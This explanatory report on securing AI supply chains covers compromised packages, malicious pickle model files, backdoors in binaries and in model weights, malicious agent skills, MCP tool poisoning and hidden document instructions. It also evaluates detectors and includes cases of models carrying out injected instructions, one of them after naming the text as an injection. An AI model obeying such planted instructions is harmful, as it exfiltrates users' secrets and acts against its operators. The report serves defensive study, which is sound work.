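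An AI bill of materials (AI-BOM) is a machine-readable inventory of the models, data, tools and packages in an AI system. Its main use is in responding to newly discovered problems. For example, if a date-handling package turns out to be malicious, the security team can search the inventory for every agent that loads it. Maruseac and colleagues plan to add some of this information, including training data sources and the model's version, to signed manifests. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, also presents signing as a step towards tamper-proof records about models.

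| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Matching hash | The file is the same one the company recorded | Whether that file was safe |
| Valid signature from the expected identity | That identity signed these files, and nobody has changed them since | Whether the signer, or a thief using the signer's account, put something harmful in them |
| Valid build record | Which platform, repository and workflow produced the package | Whether hostile code ran during the build |
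| AI-BOM | Which components the supplier declared | Undeclared components, and whether the declared ones are safe |

### Malware with a valid build record

On 11 May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that they released 84 versions in six minutes. The malicious versions had valid build records because the attackers had taken over the process that produces those records.

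In SLSA's account, the attackers opened a pull request against TanStack's repository from a fork. A misconfigured workflow ran their code with the project's privileges, and the code planted files in a cache shared with other builds. The release workflow later loaded those files, and code in them took the workflow's identity token from memory and used it to publish the packages.

The build records correctly identified TanStack's repository, release workflow and build platform, so a customer who checked for the expected builder would have accepted the packages. The SLSA project argues that a Level 3 platform would have prevented this attack, because Level 3 requires the platform to stop one build from planting files in another's cache. The project has an interest in defending its framework, but the requirement is in the specification. Kurmi (2026), writing for the security vendor StepSecurity,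 described the records as Level 3. The SLSA project says that the built-in records of npm, the registry that hosts the packages, reach only Level 2.

The one visible sign of trouble was that both workflow runs that published malware ended in failure, yet new packages appeared. SLSA says an alert on this combination would have caught the attack within minutes. Kurmi says StepSecurity's package analysis tool detected the malware. That is a vendor's claim about its own product, though it makes sense that inspecting the contents would find what the build record couldn't show. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was among the companies hit the same day. The security firm Mandiant later found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the code Grafana delivers to users.

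Three weeks later, attackers published more than 30 malicious packages under a Red Hat name. BoostSecurity Labs' *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* reports that these packages also had valid build records and passed npm's check for trusted publishers. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, traced the attack to an employee's compromised GitHub account, which let the attackers bypass code review.

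These two attacks call for different remedies. Isolating builds would not have stopped someone who could start a build of their own code from an employee's account. A customer could require evidence that a second person reviewed the source, and a newer part of the SLSA framework records this evidence. SLSA also suggests getting packages from an independent party that rebuilds them from source on its own machines. Rebuilding would have avoided TanStack's poisoned cache, but it doesn't remove malware that is in the source commit.

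### Reading a package without running it

Static inspection of the date-handling package starts by unpacking it completely, including any nested archives. The scanner then lists what it finds, such as install scripts, compiled programs, web addresses, and calls that start other programs or open network connections. A date library has little reason to contain any of these, except perhaps some compiled code for speed.

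Comparing the package with its previous version makes the list much shorter. If a minor update to a date library adds an install script and a new web address, a reviewer can go straight to those two changes. The comparison needs a clean earlier version, and the company may not have one it trusts if it has never used the package. In that case the reviewer should at least confirm that it is the package the agent meant, since agents sometimes ask for packages that don't exist.

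### Why loading a pickle file can run code

Many models come as pickle files. Pickle, Python's built-in way of saving objects, stores them as a list of instructions for rebuilding them. When someone loads the file, a small interpreter carries out the instructions. Some create a number or a list. Others import a Python function and call it, which lets pickle rebuild almost any object. An attacker can use the same feature to run a command on the machine while the file loads, before anyone uses the model. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that malicious models on Hugging Face have stolen credentials and opened reverse shells, which give an outsider a command line on the victim's machine.

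The safetensors format, which Hugging Face released in 2022, stores only the values of the model's weights. The file cannot specify function calls, so a loader only has to read numbers. If a publisher offers both safetensors and pickle files, the company should use the safetensors version and block the pickle version, because publishers often leave the pickle file in the repository after converting it.

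Pickle is still common. Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 9.3% of similarly popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The difference is consistent with new projects choosing safer formats while people keep downloading old models, but it doesn't measure a decline because the second figure excludes older repositories.

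### Restricted loaders and their cost

A company that needs a pickle model can use a restricted loader, which lets the file call only functions on an approved list. PyTorch, the most common framework for building models, has used one by default since November 2024. Its list is short, and Kellas and colleagues found that 15.4% of 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories contained a model the loader could not load. To make their models work, the developers of Flair, a language-processing library, turned off the restricted loader in their code, so their users lost the protection without choosing to.

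PickleBall makes a separate list for each library. It analyses the library's source code to find which functions its models need, then allows only those during loading. Kellas and colleagues tested it on 84 malicious and 252 harmless models, along with the PyTorch loader and two scanners:

| Tool | How it works | Malicious models missed | Harmless models blocked or flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Reads the file and looks for forbidden functions | 9 of 84 | 16 of 252 |
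| ModelTracer | Loads the file and watches what it does | 40 of 84 | 0 of 252 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | One approved list for all models | 0 of 84 | 95 of 252 |
| PickleBall | An approved list for each library | 0 of 84 | 51 of 252 |

Both loaders stopped every attack, but PickleBall blocked a fifth of the harmless models. It loaded only 15 of 51 models from one popular image-recognition library. Someone who can't load a model and has a deadline to meet may do what Flair's developers did. Kellas and colleagues also accept that an attacker might combine approved functions to do harm, although they know of no such attack on models.

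### What scanners miss and what they flag by mistake

A scanner reports on a file, and the user decides whether to use it. Common scanners assess a pickle file mainly by the names of the functions it imports, which are weak evidence of an attack. For example, Python's `getattr`, which looks up an attribute of an object, appears in attacks but also in many harmless image-recognition models.

DITTO, a scanner built by Qin and colleagues, examines how a model file uses each function. It uses the normal machine-learning library to find the file's pickle instructions, so it reads the same ones that would run on a user's machine. It then works through them without executing any that are risky, and records what each step would import, call or change. It filters out the routine steps and gives the rest to a language model, which decides whether they look like part of rebuilding the saved model. In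 one malicious example, the filtering reduced 258 recorded steps to two.

Qin and colleagues tested DITTO and three older scanners on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. The percentages cover only the files that each scanner managed to read:

| Scanner | Files read (of 1,051) | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed | Time per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 833 | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.16 s |
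| PickleScan | 1,033 | 28.7% | 0% | 0.21 s |
| Fickling | 1,039 | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.25 s |
| DITTO | 1,051 | 0.7% | 0% | 4.21 s |

PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, has a perfect detection rate in this table only because Qin and colleagues didn't count as misses the seven malicious files that none of the older scanners could read. A company should treat an unreadable file as a failed check.

Because malicious files are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce many more false alarms than real detections. Hugging Face had labelled 21 of the popular pickle files in the study "unsafe", but Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 and found them harmless. If one file in 10,000 is malicious, a company that scanned 10,000 files would get about 2,870 false alarms from PickleScan, 490 from ModelScan and 70 from DITTO, and at most one real detection from each. Someone could check 70 files by hand,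 especially as DITTO shows the steps behind each verdict, but checking 2,870 would be impractical.

DITTO's results depend heavily on the language model it uses. It missed 24 of the 92 malicious files when GPT-4.1-nano replaced the default DeepSeek model, but made no mistakes with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Qin and colleagues examined the 20 false alarms from three runs of the default version and found that in seven of them, the model's reasoning concluded that the file was harmless but its final verdict was malicious.

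DITTO's language model reads text that an attacker wrote, so like any agent it is vulnerable to prompt injection. In a preliminary test, Qin and colleagues added a message telling the model to ignore warnings, and DITTO still reported the attack. They accept that a more sophisticated message might succeed. They designed both the scanner and the benchmark, so the figures need confirming on someone else's files.

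Scanners have trouble with other formats too. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) tested the scanners on Hugging Face against attacks that used Keras and skops files, two alternatives to pickle. PickleScan detected none of the attacks. JFrog's scanner flagged some malicious Keras models, but it also flagged harmless ones that contained a similar component and didn't recognise the skops files as models. The fact that a file isn't in pickle format therefore doesn't reliably indicate that it is safe.

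### Running a package in isolation

For a dynamic inspection of the date-handling package, the security team could set up a sandbox with no real credentials in it and work through these steps:

1. Record the files and running processes.
2. Install the package and let any install script run.
3. Call its functions on ordinary dates, including the day-before-month format from the customer's ticket.
4. List every file the package read or changed, every process it started and every address it contacted.
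5. Compare the list with what a date library needs, which is its own files and perhaps the system's time-zone data.

An attempt to read SSH keys would stand out at the last step, however well the author had disguised the code. But the comparison needs a good description of normal behaviour. ModelTracer, the tool in the PickleBall test that loads each model and monitors it, missed almost half of the malicious models. It raises an alert for a few actions, such as opening a network connection, but not for reading or writing files, so it would not have flagged a ticket-sorting model that read the company's password file.

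A test run in which nothing suspicious happens is only weak evidence that a package is safe. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) describes a malicious release of Trivy, the company's open-source scanner, that installed a second program on developers' machines but not on GitHub's build servers. This program waited five minutes before contacting the attackers' server, which at first sent back only a link to a joke music video. Two days later, the server was sending malware. A short test on the first day would have recorded the release stealing credentials, but would not have shown what the second program was for.

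The value of a quiet run is easy to estimate. Suppose 1% of the packages in some group are malicious, and a test run exposes 52% of those, which is ModelTracer's rate on malicious models. The chance that a package is malicious after a quiet run is:

(0.01 × 0.48) / (0.01 × 0.48 + 0.99) ≈ 0.005

The run has cut the risk from 1% to about 0.5%. That reduction justifies a few minutes of computer time, but it doesn't justify giving the package access to the company's secrets.

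### Can AI agents find backdoors in compiled programs?

Some packages include compiled programs, or binaries, for which the company has no source code. Compilation turns readable code into processor instructions and discards most of the names and structure. A decompiler can produce an approximate version of the source, but a person may need days to understand it. An AI agent that could reliably understand decompiled code would make deep inspection practical for ordinary packages.

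Quesma, a software company, built the BinaryAudit benchmark to test this. In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) describe adding backdoors by hand to open-source network programs, such as web servers. They gave agents the compiled programs and free reverse-engineering tools. To pass most of the detection tasks, an agent had to say whether there was a backdoor and give the address of the function that contained it. Other tasks used clean programs to measure false alarms.

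Quesma's benchmark page, *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, covers 33 tasks and 26 models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview share the highest listed detection rate, 49%, but Gemini also flagged 17% of clean programs. GPT-5.2-Codex, at its highest reasoning setting, found 46% of the backdoors with no false alarms. It would be more useful in practice than either of the leaders if that result held up on more programs. Grabowski and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of 28% across all models and think a practical malware detector needs a rate below 0.001%.

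Sometimes a model found the malicious code but did not recognize it as a backdoor. In one task, the team had changed a network server to run any command it received in a certain kind of message. Claude Opus 4.6 found the function and saw that it ran commands, but it decided this was probably a normal feature and never checked where the commands came from. In another task, the older Claude Opus 4.5 found a similar backdoor within five minutes by noticing that a web server's library could run commands and tracing which function did so.

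Grabowski and colleagues say that a skilled person could have found these backdoors relatively easily, so the agents might do worse against an attacker who hid one carefully. The benchmark also leaves out programs written in Go, because the free tools couldn't handle them. The best detection rate rose from 21% for a model released in March 2025 to 49% for one released in February 2026. The rise hasn't been smooth, since GPT-5.4, a newer model on the page, scored between 2% and 18% depending on its settings, but models released since then could be much better. For now, an agent's report of a backdoor is a good reason for a person to look at a particular function, but a report that a program is clean is much weaker evidence.

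### Backdoors in a model's weights

The ticket-sorting model might still have a backdoor even if the company chooses a safetensors file, verifies its signature and scans it with every tool described here. Malicious code in a model file attacks the computer that loads it, while a backdoor in the weights changes the model's answers when its input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. A file scanner can't detect the backdoor because the weights of a backdoored model are numbers like any others.

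An attacker can plant a backdoor in a language model without access to the publisher's systems, because developers train these models on huge amounts of text from the internet, where anyone can publish a document. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports training models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included poisoned documents. About 250 of these documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every model size, although the largest training set was more than 40 times the size of the smallest.

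Earlier research assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. If the number of documents needed stays the same, a model's size offers no such protection, and the developer has to find the same 250 documents in a much larger dataset. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later, smaller round of training that adapts a model to a task. Their largest model is small by current standards, and a more complicated backdoor might need more documents.

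Testing is unlikely to expose a poisoned model that misbehaves only when it sees a secret trigger phrase. If the trigger is three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possible phrases, and trying them all at 1,000 a second would take about 4,000 years. A signature doesn't rule out poisoning either, because the publisher may have signed the model without knowing about the poisoned data. A record of the training data's sources would help an investigator once someone had identified a poisoned source.

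The company can still limit what a backdoor could do. The ticket-sorting model only needs to choose from a list of products, so ordinary code can reject any other output. A triggered backdoor could then do little more than send a ticket to the wrong team. The coding agent's model is harder to restrict, since its job is to write code that nobody has specified in advance.

### When attackers compromise the scanner

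A scanner is also a package, and it is a tempting target because it often runs inside the build pipeline, close to the company's passwords and keys, and people expect it to read everything. In March 2026, attackers took over Trivy, a scanner that many companies use to check their software for known vulnerabilities.

According to Aqua Security, the attackers stole a privileged token in late February by exploiting a misconfiguration in Trivy's automated workflows. Aqua found out and replaced its credentials on 1 March, but missed some. On 19 March the attackers used the remaining access to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also altered the add-on that runs Trivy in GitHub workflows, pointing 76 of its 77 version labels (75 elsewhere in Aqua's account) to malicious code. Three days later they published more malicious versions.

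Companies could be compromised without installing an update, because workflows that requested an old, familiar version of the add-on received the attackers' code under the same label. That code collected cloud credentials, SSH keys and other secrets, sent them out, and then ran the real scan, so users saw the results they expected. GitHub displayed an "Immutable" badge next to the altered versions. Minimus' *Trivy v0.69.4 Software Supply Chain Attack* reports that the campaign then spread to other projects, including LiteLLM, a library for calling language models.

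Referring to the add-on by the full hash of a specific commit, as Aqua advises companies to do, would have protected many of these users. An attacker can move a version label but can't make different code match the same hash. A static comparison with the latest clean version would also have worked, because the code behind each altered label differed from it in only one file.

Aqua's paid products were not affected because they use a separate copy of Trivy that lags behind the public one and goes through a security review first. Any company can wait a few days before adopting a new release, which gives other people time to find malware in it. This also delays security fixes, so urgent ones need an exception. Waiting would not have helped anyone whose workflow used a label that had been moved.

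The company in the bug-ticket example should restrict its scanner as it restricts the coding agent. It can run the scanner in a sandbox that holds a read-only copy of the package and no credentials, and allow outbound connections only to the service that supplies vulnerability data. An attacker who compromised the scanner could still make it report a malicious package as clean, but would have very little to steal.

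## Inspecting skills, tool descriptions and documents

The regression-test skill that a teammate downloaded includes a script, which the company can scan and run in a sandbox like any other code. But most of the skill is SKILL.md, a text file of instructions in plain English. The error-tracking company's tool descriptions and the customer's bug report are also in plain English. An attacker can use any of these to steer the agent without writing any code.

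### Why text can act like code

*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia et al., 2026) describes how an agent loads a skill. At the start of a session, the agent reads the skill's name and short description. If a user's request matches the description, it reads the rest of SKILL.md, then runs the commands and scripts the instructions call for. An instruction in SKILL.md to install a helper program can therefore have the same effect as an install script.

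Malicious written instructions are less certain to work than malicious code, because a model may ignore them. Guo and colleagues generated 3,757 candidate malicious skills and ran each one with a real coding agent in a sandbox. The intended harm occurred in 94.5% of the skills that hid it in code and 75.8% of those that relied on written instructions.

A written instruction may contain nothing that a code scanner looks for, and its wording alone often doesn't reveal whether it is malicious. Many legitimate skills include instructions to install a program or read an access token. Whether such an instruction is justified depends on the skill's purpose. For example, reading cloud credentials makes sense for a deployment skill but not for one that writes regression tests. VirusTotal, a service that checks files with about 70 antivirus engines, detected only 21.6% of the malicious skills in Guo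 and colleagues' benchmark.

### How many skills are malicious

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 31,132 skills collected from two marketplaces in December 2025, using a scanner that combines code analysis and language-model classifiers. It reports that 26.1% had at least one vulnerability and 5.2% had a severe one that strongly suggested malicious intent. Its definition of a vulnerability covers deliberate malware, careless code and anything that could enable harm even if nobody intended it, so a skill that asks for more permissions than it needs would count.

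A month later, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills from the same two marketplaces and looked only for deliberate harm. They used pattern matching and a language model to narrow these to 4,287 suspicious skills, then ran each one in a container stocked with fake API and SSH keys while monitoring its files, system calls and network traffic. When run, 762 of the skills did something suspicious. Two researchers then examined the logs and code and confirmed that 157 skills were malicious, or 0.16% of the collection. The marketplaces removed all 157.

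The first percentage is about 160 times the second, mainly because the studies counted different things. A skill that could leak a password counts toward the first percentage, but it counts toward the second only if the researchers saw it do something harmful and judged that its author intended the harm.

The lower figure is also a minimum. The researchers reviewed 413 of the suspicious skills they hadn't confirmed and found that 1.9% were attacks they had missed. Another 93.2% contained triggers that hadn't fired during the 60-second test. If many of those triggers are harmful, the true number of malicious skills is far higher than 157.

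In the confirmed cases, 84.2% of the flaws were in SKILL.md and 8.5% were in scripts. A company that scans only the scripts would miss most of them.

The rate also depends on the marketplace and the date. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit by Koi Research that found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw, or about 12%. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a Cisco estimate from March that a single campaign had planted over 800 malicious skills, roughly 20% of the registry. By 31 May, ClawHub's automated review labelled 206 of 67,453 skills malicious, or 0.3%. The marketplace had grown a lot by then, and the counts use different methods, so they don't show how much of the fall came from removing malware. One attacker can also change the rate considerably. Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and traced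 81% of them to two accounts.

### Scanners disagree about the same skills

Koc and colleagues compared the results of three scanners on those 67,453 skills. ClawHub's review had labelled each skill clean, suspicious or malicious:

| Scanner | What it examines | Skills flagged | Share of "suspicious" skills flagged | Share of "malicious" skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Bundled files, for known malware | 5,225 | 12.7% | 72.8% |
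| Static analysis | Risky patterns in code and text | 4,434 | 12.0% | 12.6% |
| SkillSpector | Instructions and the access a skill asks for | 32,856 | 75.3% | 6.8% |

Three scanners together flagged 35,600 skills. All three flagged only 468 of these, and 81.9% were flagged by just one scanner.

Much of this disagreement arises because VirusTotal looks for malware, while SkillSpector looks for skills that could do a lot of damage, including legitimate ones. SkillSpector gave its maximum risk score of 100 to a skill that copies a user's meeting notes to local files. ClawHub labelled the same skill clean because it uses the user's existing login and openly describes what it does. The high score reflects how much access the user would be granting.

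The labels aren't reliable enough to show which scanner is right. GPT-5.5 assigned almost all of them, with access to the scanners' results. The researchers also work for the foundation behind OpenClaw and for NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector.

*Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) argues for measuring malicious intent and risky capability separately. This is useful because the two problems need different responses. A company should reject a malicious skill, but it may accept a powerful one with no malicious intent and limit the agent's permissions while it uses the skill.

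*Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found similar disagreement among five scanners on 27,111 skills from another marketplace, Skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, but all five flagged only 33.

The researchers then examined whether the project around a skill could explain the alerts. For example, a skill that opens network connections looks less strange inside a repository for a network-monitoring program. They had a language model compare each skill with its repository's documentation and code in 2,887 cases where two scanners had both raised serious alerts. Only 15 cases, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious. The analysis cost about $24.

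This suggests that many alerts are false, but it doesn't establish that 99.48% of the flagged skills are safe. The model read only short extracts from each repository, and an attacker can write a convincing repository to go with a malicious skill. Two researchers checked 18 of the repositories by hand and judged them all harmless. With a sample that small, up to about 15% of the repositories could be malicious at 95% confidence. The comparison also left out ClawHub, whose skills don't come with a repository.

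### Poisoned tool descriptions

When the coding agent connects to the error-tracking company's MCP server, the harness copies the server's tool descriptions into the prompt. In an attack called tool poisoning, someone who controls the server hides instructions in a description.

A poisoned tool can affect an agent that never calls it. Its description might, for example, make a false claim about how email works on the system, and the agent may then change the recipient when it uses a legitimate email tool.

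*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,348 attacks based on 45 real MCP servers. Across 20 model configurations, the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average, and 72.8% of the time against the most vulnerable model, OpenAI's o1-mini. Every model refused in fewer than 3% of cases. The study counted an attack as successful if the model wrote the harmful tool call, without checking what the call would have done.

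Those models are now old. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested 18 mostly newer models, executed the tool calls, and set up a server to receive any stolen data. They combined the models with 11 agent frameworks and one direct connection to OpenAI's API, and tried 45 attack scenarios on each combination. The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of valid runs. In most successful runs, the agent called the attacker's tool but no data left the machine. A secret reached the researchers' server in 12.1% of successful runs, or about 256.

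Attack success rates varied widely between models, with 0.4% against Claude Fable 5 and 49.7% against Amazon Nova Pro. Wang and colleagues had found that more capable models were often easier to fool because they follow instructions better, but the Claude Fable 5 result shows that this needn't be true of newer models. Recognising an attack doesn't always prevent it, as Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes described the text as a prompt injection and then carried out the instruction anyway.

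The choice of framework mattered much less. Attacks succeeded 23% to 26% of the time against nine of the frameworks, and Shaikh and Montaruli found no deliberate defence against tool poisoning in the code of any of them. Two others did better by accident. One does not load two tools with the same name, which blocks attacks that imitate an existing tool. The researchers sent five reports to four vendors, who rejected them all.

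A company can check tool descriptions before they reach the model. Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that searches descriptions for suspicious patterns. It rejected 20 of the 45 attack scenarios, but also 7.2% of 125 harmless descriptions. It missed some attacks because only 26 of the scenarios used the description field, while the others used routes such as a tool's results. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) also found that existing scanners gave too little protection against malicious servers.

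A person who reads the description may miss the attack too. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examines descriptions containing special characters that don't appear on screen, so the model receives text that the reviewer never saw. The harness can prevent this by removing such characters before the review, then sending the model exactly the text that the reviewer approved.

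The company could also replace the server's descriptions with its own. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) describes TRUSTDESC, a system that generates a new description from a tool's code. That would work for a local MCP server whose code the company has, but not for the error-tracking company's remote one. For that server, the company could write short descriptions of the few tools the agent needs and have the harness block any tool that changes after approval, but crash reports would still reach the model as outside text.

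### Cleaning documents and web pages

The customer might attach a spreadsheet or PDF to the bug ticket. Content disarm and reconstruction (CDR) is an established way to make such files safer. It doesn't try to recognise attacks. It treats every file as unsafe and builds a clean copy:

1. The software works out the file's real type from its contents, because an attacker can choose any file name. It rejects types that the company doesn't accept.
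2. It separates the file into its parts, such as text, tables, images, macros and embedded files.
3. It keeps only the kinds of content on a permitted list.
4. It builds a new file from that content and gives the agent the new file. The original goes into quarantine.

Content disarm and reconstruction (CDR) removes macros, scripts, embedded programs and links that fetch outside content when someone opens the file. With a strict list of allowed content, it also removes comments, hidden layers and metadata. CDR can stop malware that no scanner has seen before because it removes every macro, harmful or not. The CDR software has to read hostile files, so it should run in a sandbox.

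CDR also removes useful content. The customer's crash depends on how a date is written, and the attached spreadsheet may store that in a cell format or formula that CDR removes. The agent could then export the clean copy without triggering the crash. A developer might need to open the original in an isolated environment to reproduce the bug.

Hidden text needs a separate rule. White letters on a white background are stored as ordinary text, so a basic CDR tool keeps them. The tool can compare the colour of the text with its background, and check for tiny letters and text beyond the edge of the page. Alternatively, it can turn each page into an image and read it back with text recognition, which keeps roughly what a person would see. Either method should catch the hidden line in the job applicant's CV. Web pages similarly need their scripts, comments and invisible elements removed before the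 agent reads them.

CDR still lets through a malicious instruction written in visible text. If the customer writes that the corrected export should also send each invoice to a certain address, the clean copy will contain that sentence, which might be a genuine feature request.

Images cause the same difficulty. *MMSkillRisk* (2026) put malicious instructions in the teaching images of 36 skills and ran five skill scanners on them. No scanner flagged more than 11.1% of the skills, and most of the alerts also appeared for the clean versions. Malicious instructions can also look harmless. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tests agents with pop-ups whose visible instructions conceal the attacker's goal.

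### Pattern rules, trained detectors and language-model judges

Pattern rules search text for suspicious words, commands or characters. They are fast and consistent, but an attacker can evade them by rewording a malicious instruction. Trained detectors learn from examples of attacks and harmless text, so they can recognise new wording if it resembles those examples. A language-model judge reads the whole item and checks whether its instructions fit its stated purpose.

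Guo and colleagues ran tools of all three kinds on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. These are some of the results:

| Tool | Method | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco Skill Scanner, basic mode | Pattern rules | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| SkillScan-Security | Pattern rules | 84.0% | 63.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Trained detector | 12.9% | 0.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Trained detector | 26.2% | 31.4% |
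| DataSentinel | Trained detector | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Language-model judge | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, language-model mode | Rules and judge | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| Sentry Skill Scanner, full mode | Rules and judge | 98.4% | 23.4% |

DataSentinel flagged nearly everything, so its high detection rate is useless here. The comparison puts the trained detectors at a disadvantage because their developers didn't design them for long files that mix instructions and code. These detectors may do better on short passages such as tool results.

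The judges have an advantage because they can compare an instruction with the skill's purpose. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) studied 82 hidden malicious skills and found that all of them paired a harmless cover story with a concealed payload. A judge may notice the mismatch, but this is harder when the attack consists only of instructions. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of the skills that hid the attack in code but 74.8% of those that put it in written instructions. Sentry's scanner caught 97.6% of the skills with written attacks, although the paper's abstract suggests that the best detector's performance collapses on such attacks.

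A detector's score also depends heavily on the test set, so a vendor could truthfully advertise very different detection rates for the same product. VirusTotal's detection rate was 21.6% on the full set but 87.9% on the 703 malicious skills from ClawHub. Most of those skills contained instructions for the agent to install malware disguised as a prerequisite, and antivirus engines are good at finding such malware.

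The benchmark may be biased in the judges' favour. A language model generated most of the malicious skills, and another had to confirm that the written attacks worked before the researchers included them. The benchmark therefore probably contains too few attacks that a language model would fail to recognise.

### When attackers adapt to the detector

These tests all used fixed attacks, but a real attacker can reword an attack after a detector catches it. Many skill scanners are free to download, so someone who writes a malicious skill can run them privately and publish only when none raises an alert.

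*The Attacker Moves Second* reports that adaptive attacks got past every detector it tested, including several used together. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites another study in which adaptive attacks beat each of eight published defences against injected instructions more than half the time. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on a small model, Qwen3-4B. On average across the defences, the strongest fixed attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time and the strongest adaptive ones 41.8%. The gap was smaller on a Llama model, at 11.5 percentage points.

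*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used a language model to attack nine defence set-ups over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the target model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that worked was ordinary code that checked the target model's responses for leaks before the user saw them, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. This is encouraging for protecting secrets, because a program can search for a known password, but a check for an unwanted line in the invoice export is much harder to write.

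One response to these results is *PromptArmor* (2025), which uses a language model to filter out injected text. The paper tests the filter against an automated attacker that learns from its failed attempts, and reports that error rates stayed low. This is better evidence than a fixed test, but the filter's developers chose both the attack method and the benchmark, and someone else's attack might succeed.

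Another reply is to check whether the agent is still doing the user's task. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks* argues that defences should do this instead of examining each piece of incoming text, as existing ones do, and proposes training models to make the check. It would help if a crash report told the coding agent to email a stranger, since that has nothing to do with fixing a date. It would help less with the customer's ticket, because the malicious request is part of the task description.

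*Beyond Pattern Matching* recommends combining detectors that work in different ways, so that an attacker has to evade all of them at once. It gives the text's origin as an example of a signal that an attacker can't easily change. This seems more promising than adding another detector of the same kind, but *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) is a reason not to assume that any combination will hold. That paper still describes detectors as useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

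A company can also give attackers less to learn from. If the detector rejects a ticket, the customer should receive a general message rather than the detector's explanation. The company can limit how many attempts each account makes. Neither measure helps against an attacker who has a copy of the detector.

### Most flagged skills can be harmless

Skills have the same false-alarm problem as model files. Suppose a marketplace has 10,000 skills and 2% of them are malicious. Its detector catches 90% of the malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. These figures are illustrative, not measurements. The results would be:

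- malicious skills flagged: 200 × 0.90 = 180
- malicious skills that pass: 200 − 180 = 20
- harmless skills flagged: 9,800 × 0.05 = 490
- total flagged: 180 + 490 = 670

Only 27% of the flagged skills are malicious. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each of the 670 flagged skills would need about 112 hours.

If only 0.16% of skills were malicious, the rate that *Do Not Mention This to the User* confirmed, the same detector would flag about 513 skills, 14 of them malicious.

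Real detectors make the trade-off starker. This table applies three of the error rates that Guo and colleagues measured to the same imaginary marketplace, with 200 malicious skills:

| Tool | Skills flagged | Malicious skills among them | Malicious skills that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 53 | 43 | 157 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 1,692 | 173 | 27 |
| Sentry Skill Scanner, full mode | 2,493 | 197 | 3 |

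VirusTotal's alerts are usually right, so a marketplace could automatically block the skills VirusTotal flags and send the judges' alerts for review. The results would depend on how closely the marketplace's skills resembled those in the benchmark.

Dana's company has an easier job because it needs only one skill, for writing regression tests, rather than 10,000. Among clean skills in Koc and colleagues' data, the median SKILL.md file was about 4,000 characters long, which takes a few minutes to read. Someone can remove any invisible characters, open the images and check whether each instruction relates to writing tests.

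The company should then keep its own copy of the version it approved. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 marketplace skills that pointed to seven abandoned repositories, where an attacker could have registered the old account name and replaced the contents. With a local copy, the company also doesn't have to review the skill again each time an agent loads it. Tickets and crash reports are harder to review in advance, because new ones arrive all day and the agent may read them before any person does.

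## Inspecting what agents produce

If the coding agent followed the hidden instruction in the customer's ticket, its pull request contains a line that sends every invoice to an outside address. The identity, permission and sandbox checks let the line through, so the company's last chance to stop it is to inspect the change before merging it.

### Holding an output until it passes

An agent's output can wait in a holding area until it passes checks that the agent cannot change. For code, the process might run like this:

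1. The agent writes to its own branch and has no permission to merge.
2. When it stops, a separate service copies the changed files into a clean environment that the agent has never used.
3. The service builds the program and runs its own copy of the checks.
4. If every check passes and any required reviewer approves, the service merges the change. It first compares hashes, so the agent can't swap in different code after the checks.
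5. If a check fails, the change stays on the branch and the agent receives a short error message.

The same process works for an email in a drafts folder or a memory entry in a queue. ReversingLabs advises companies to analyse code an agent writes as they would any third-party contribution, and have a person review it before merging.

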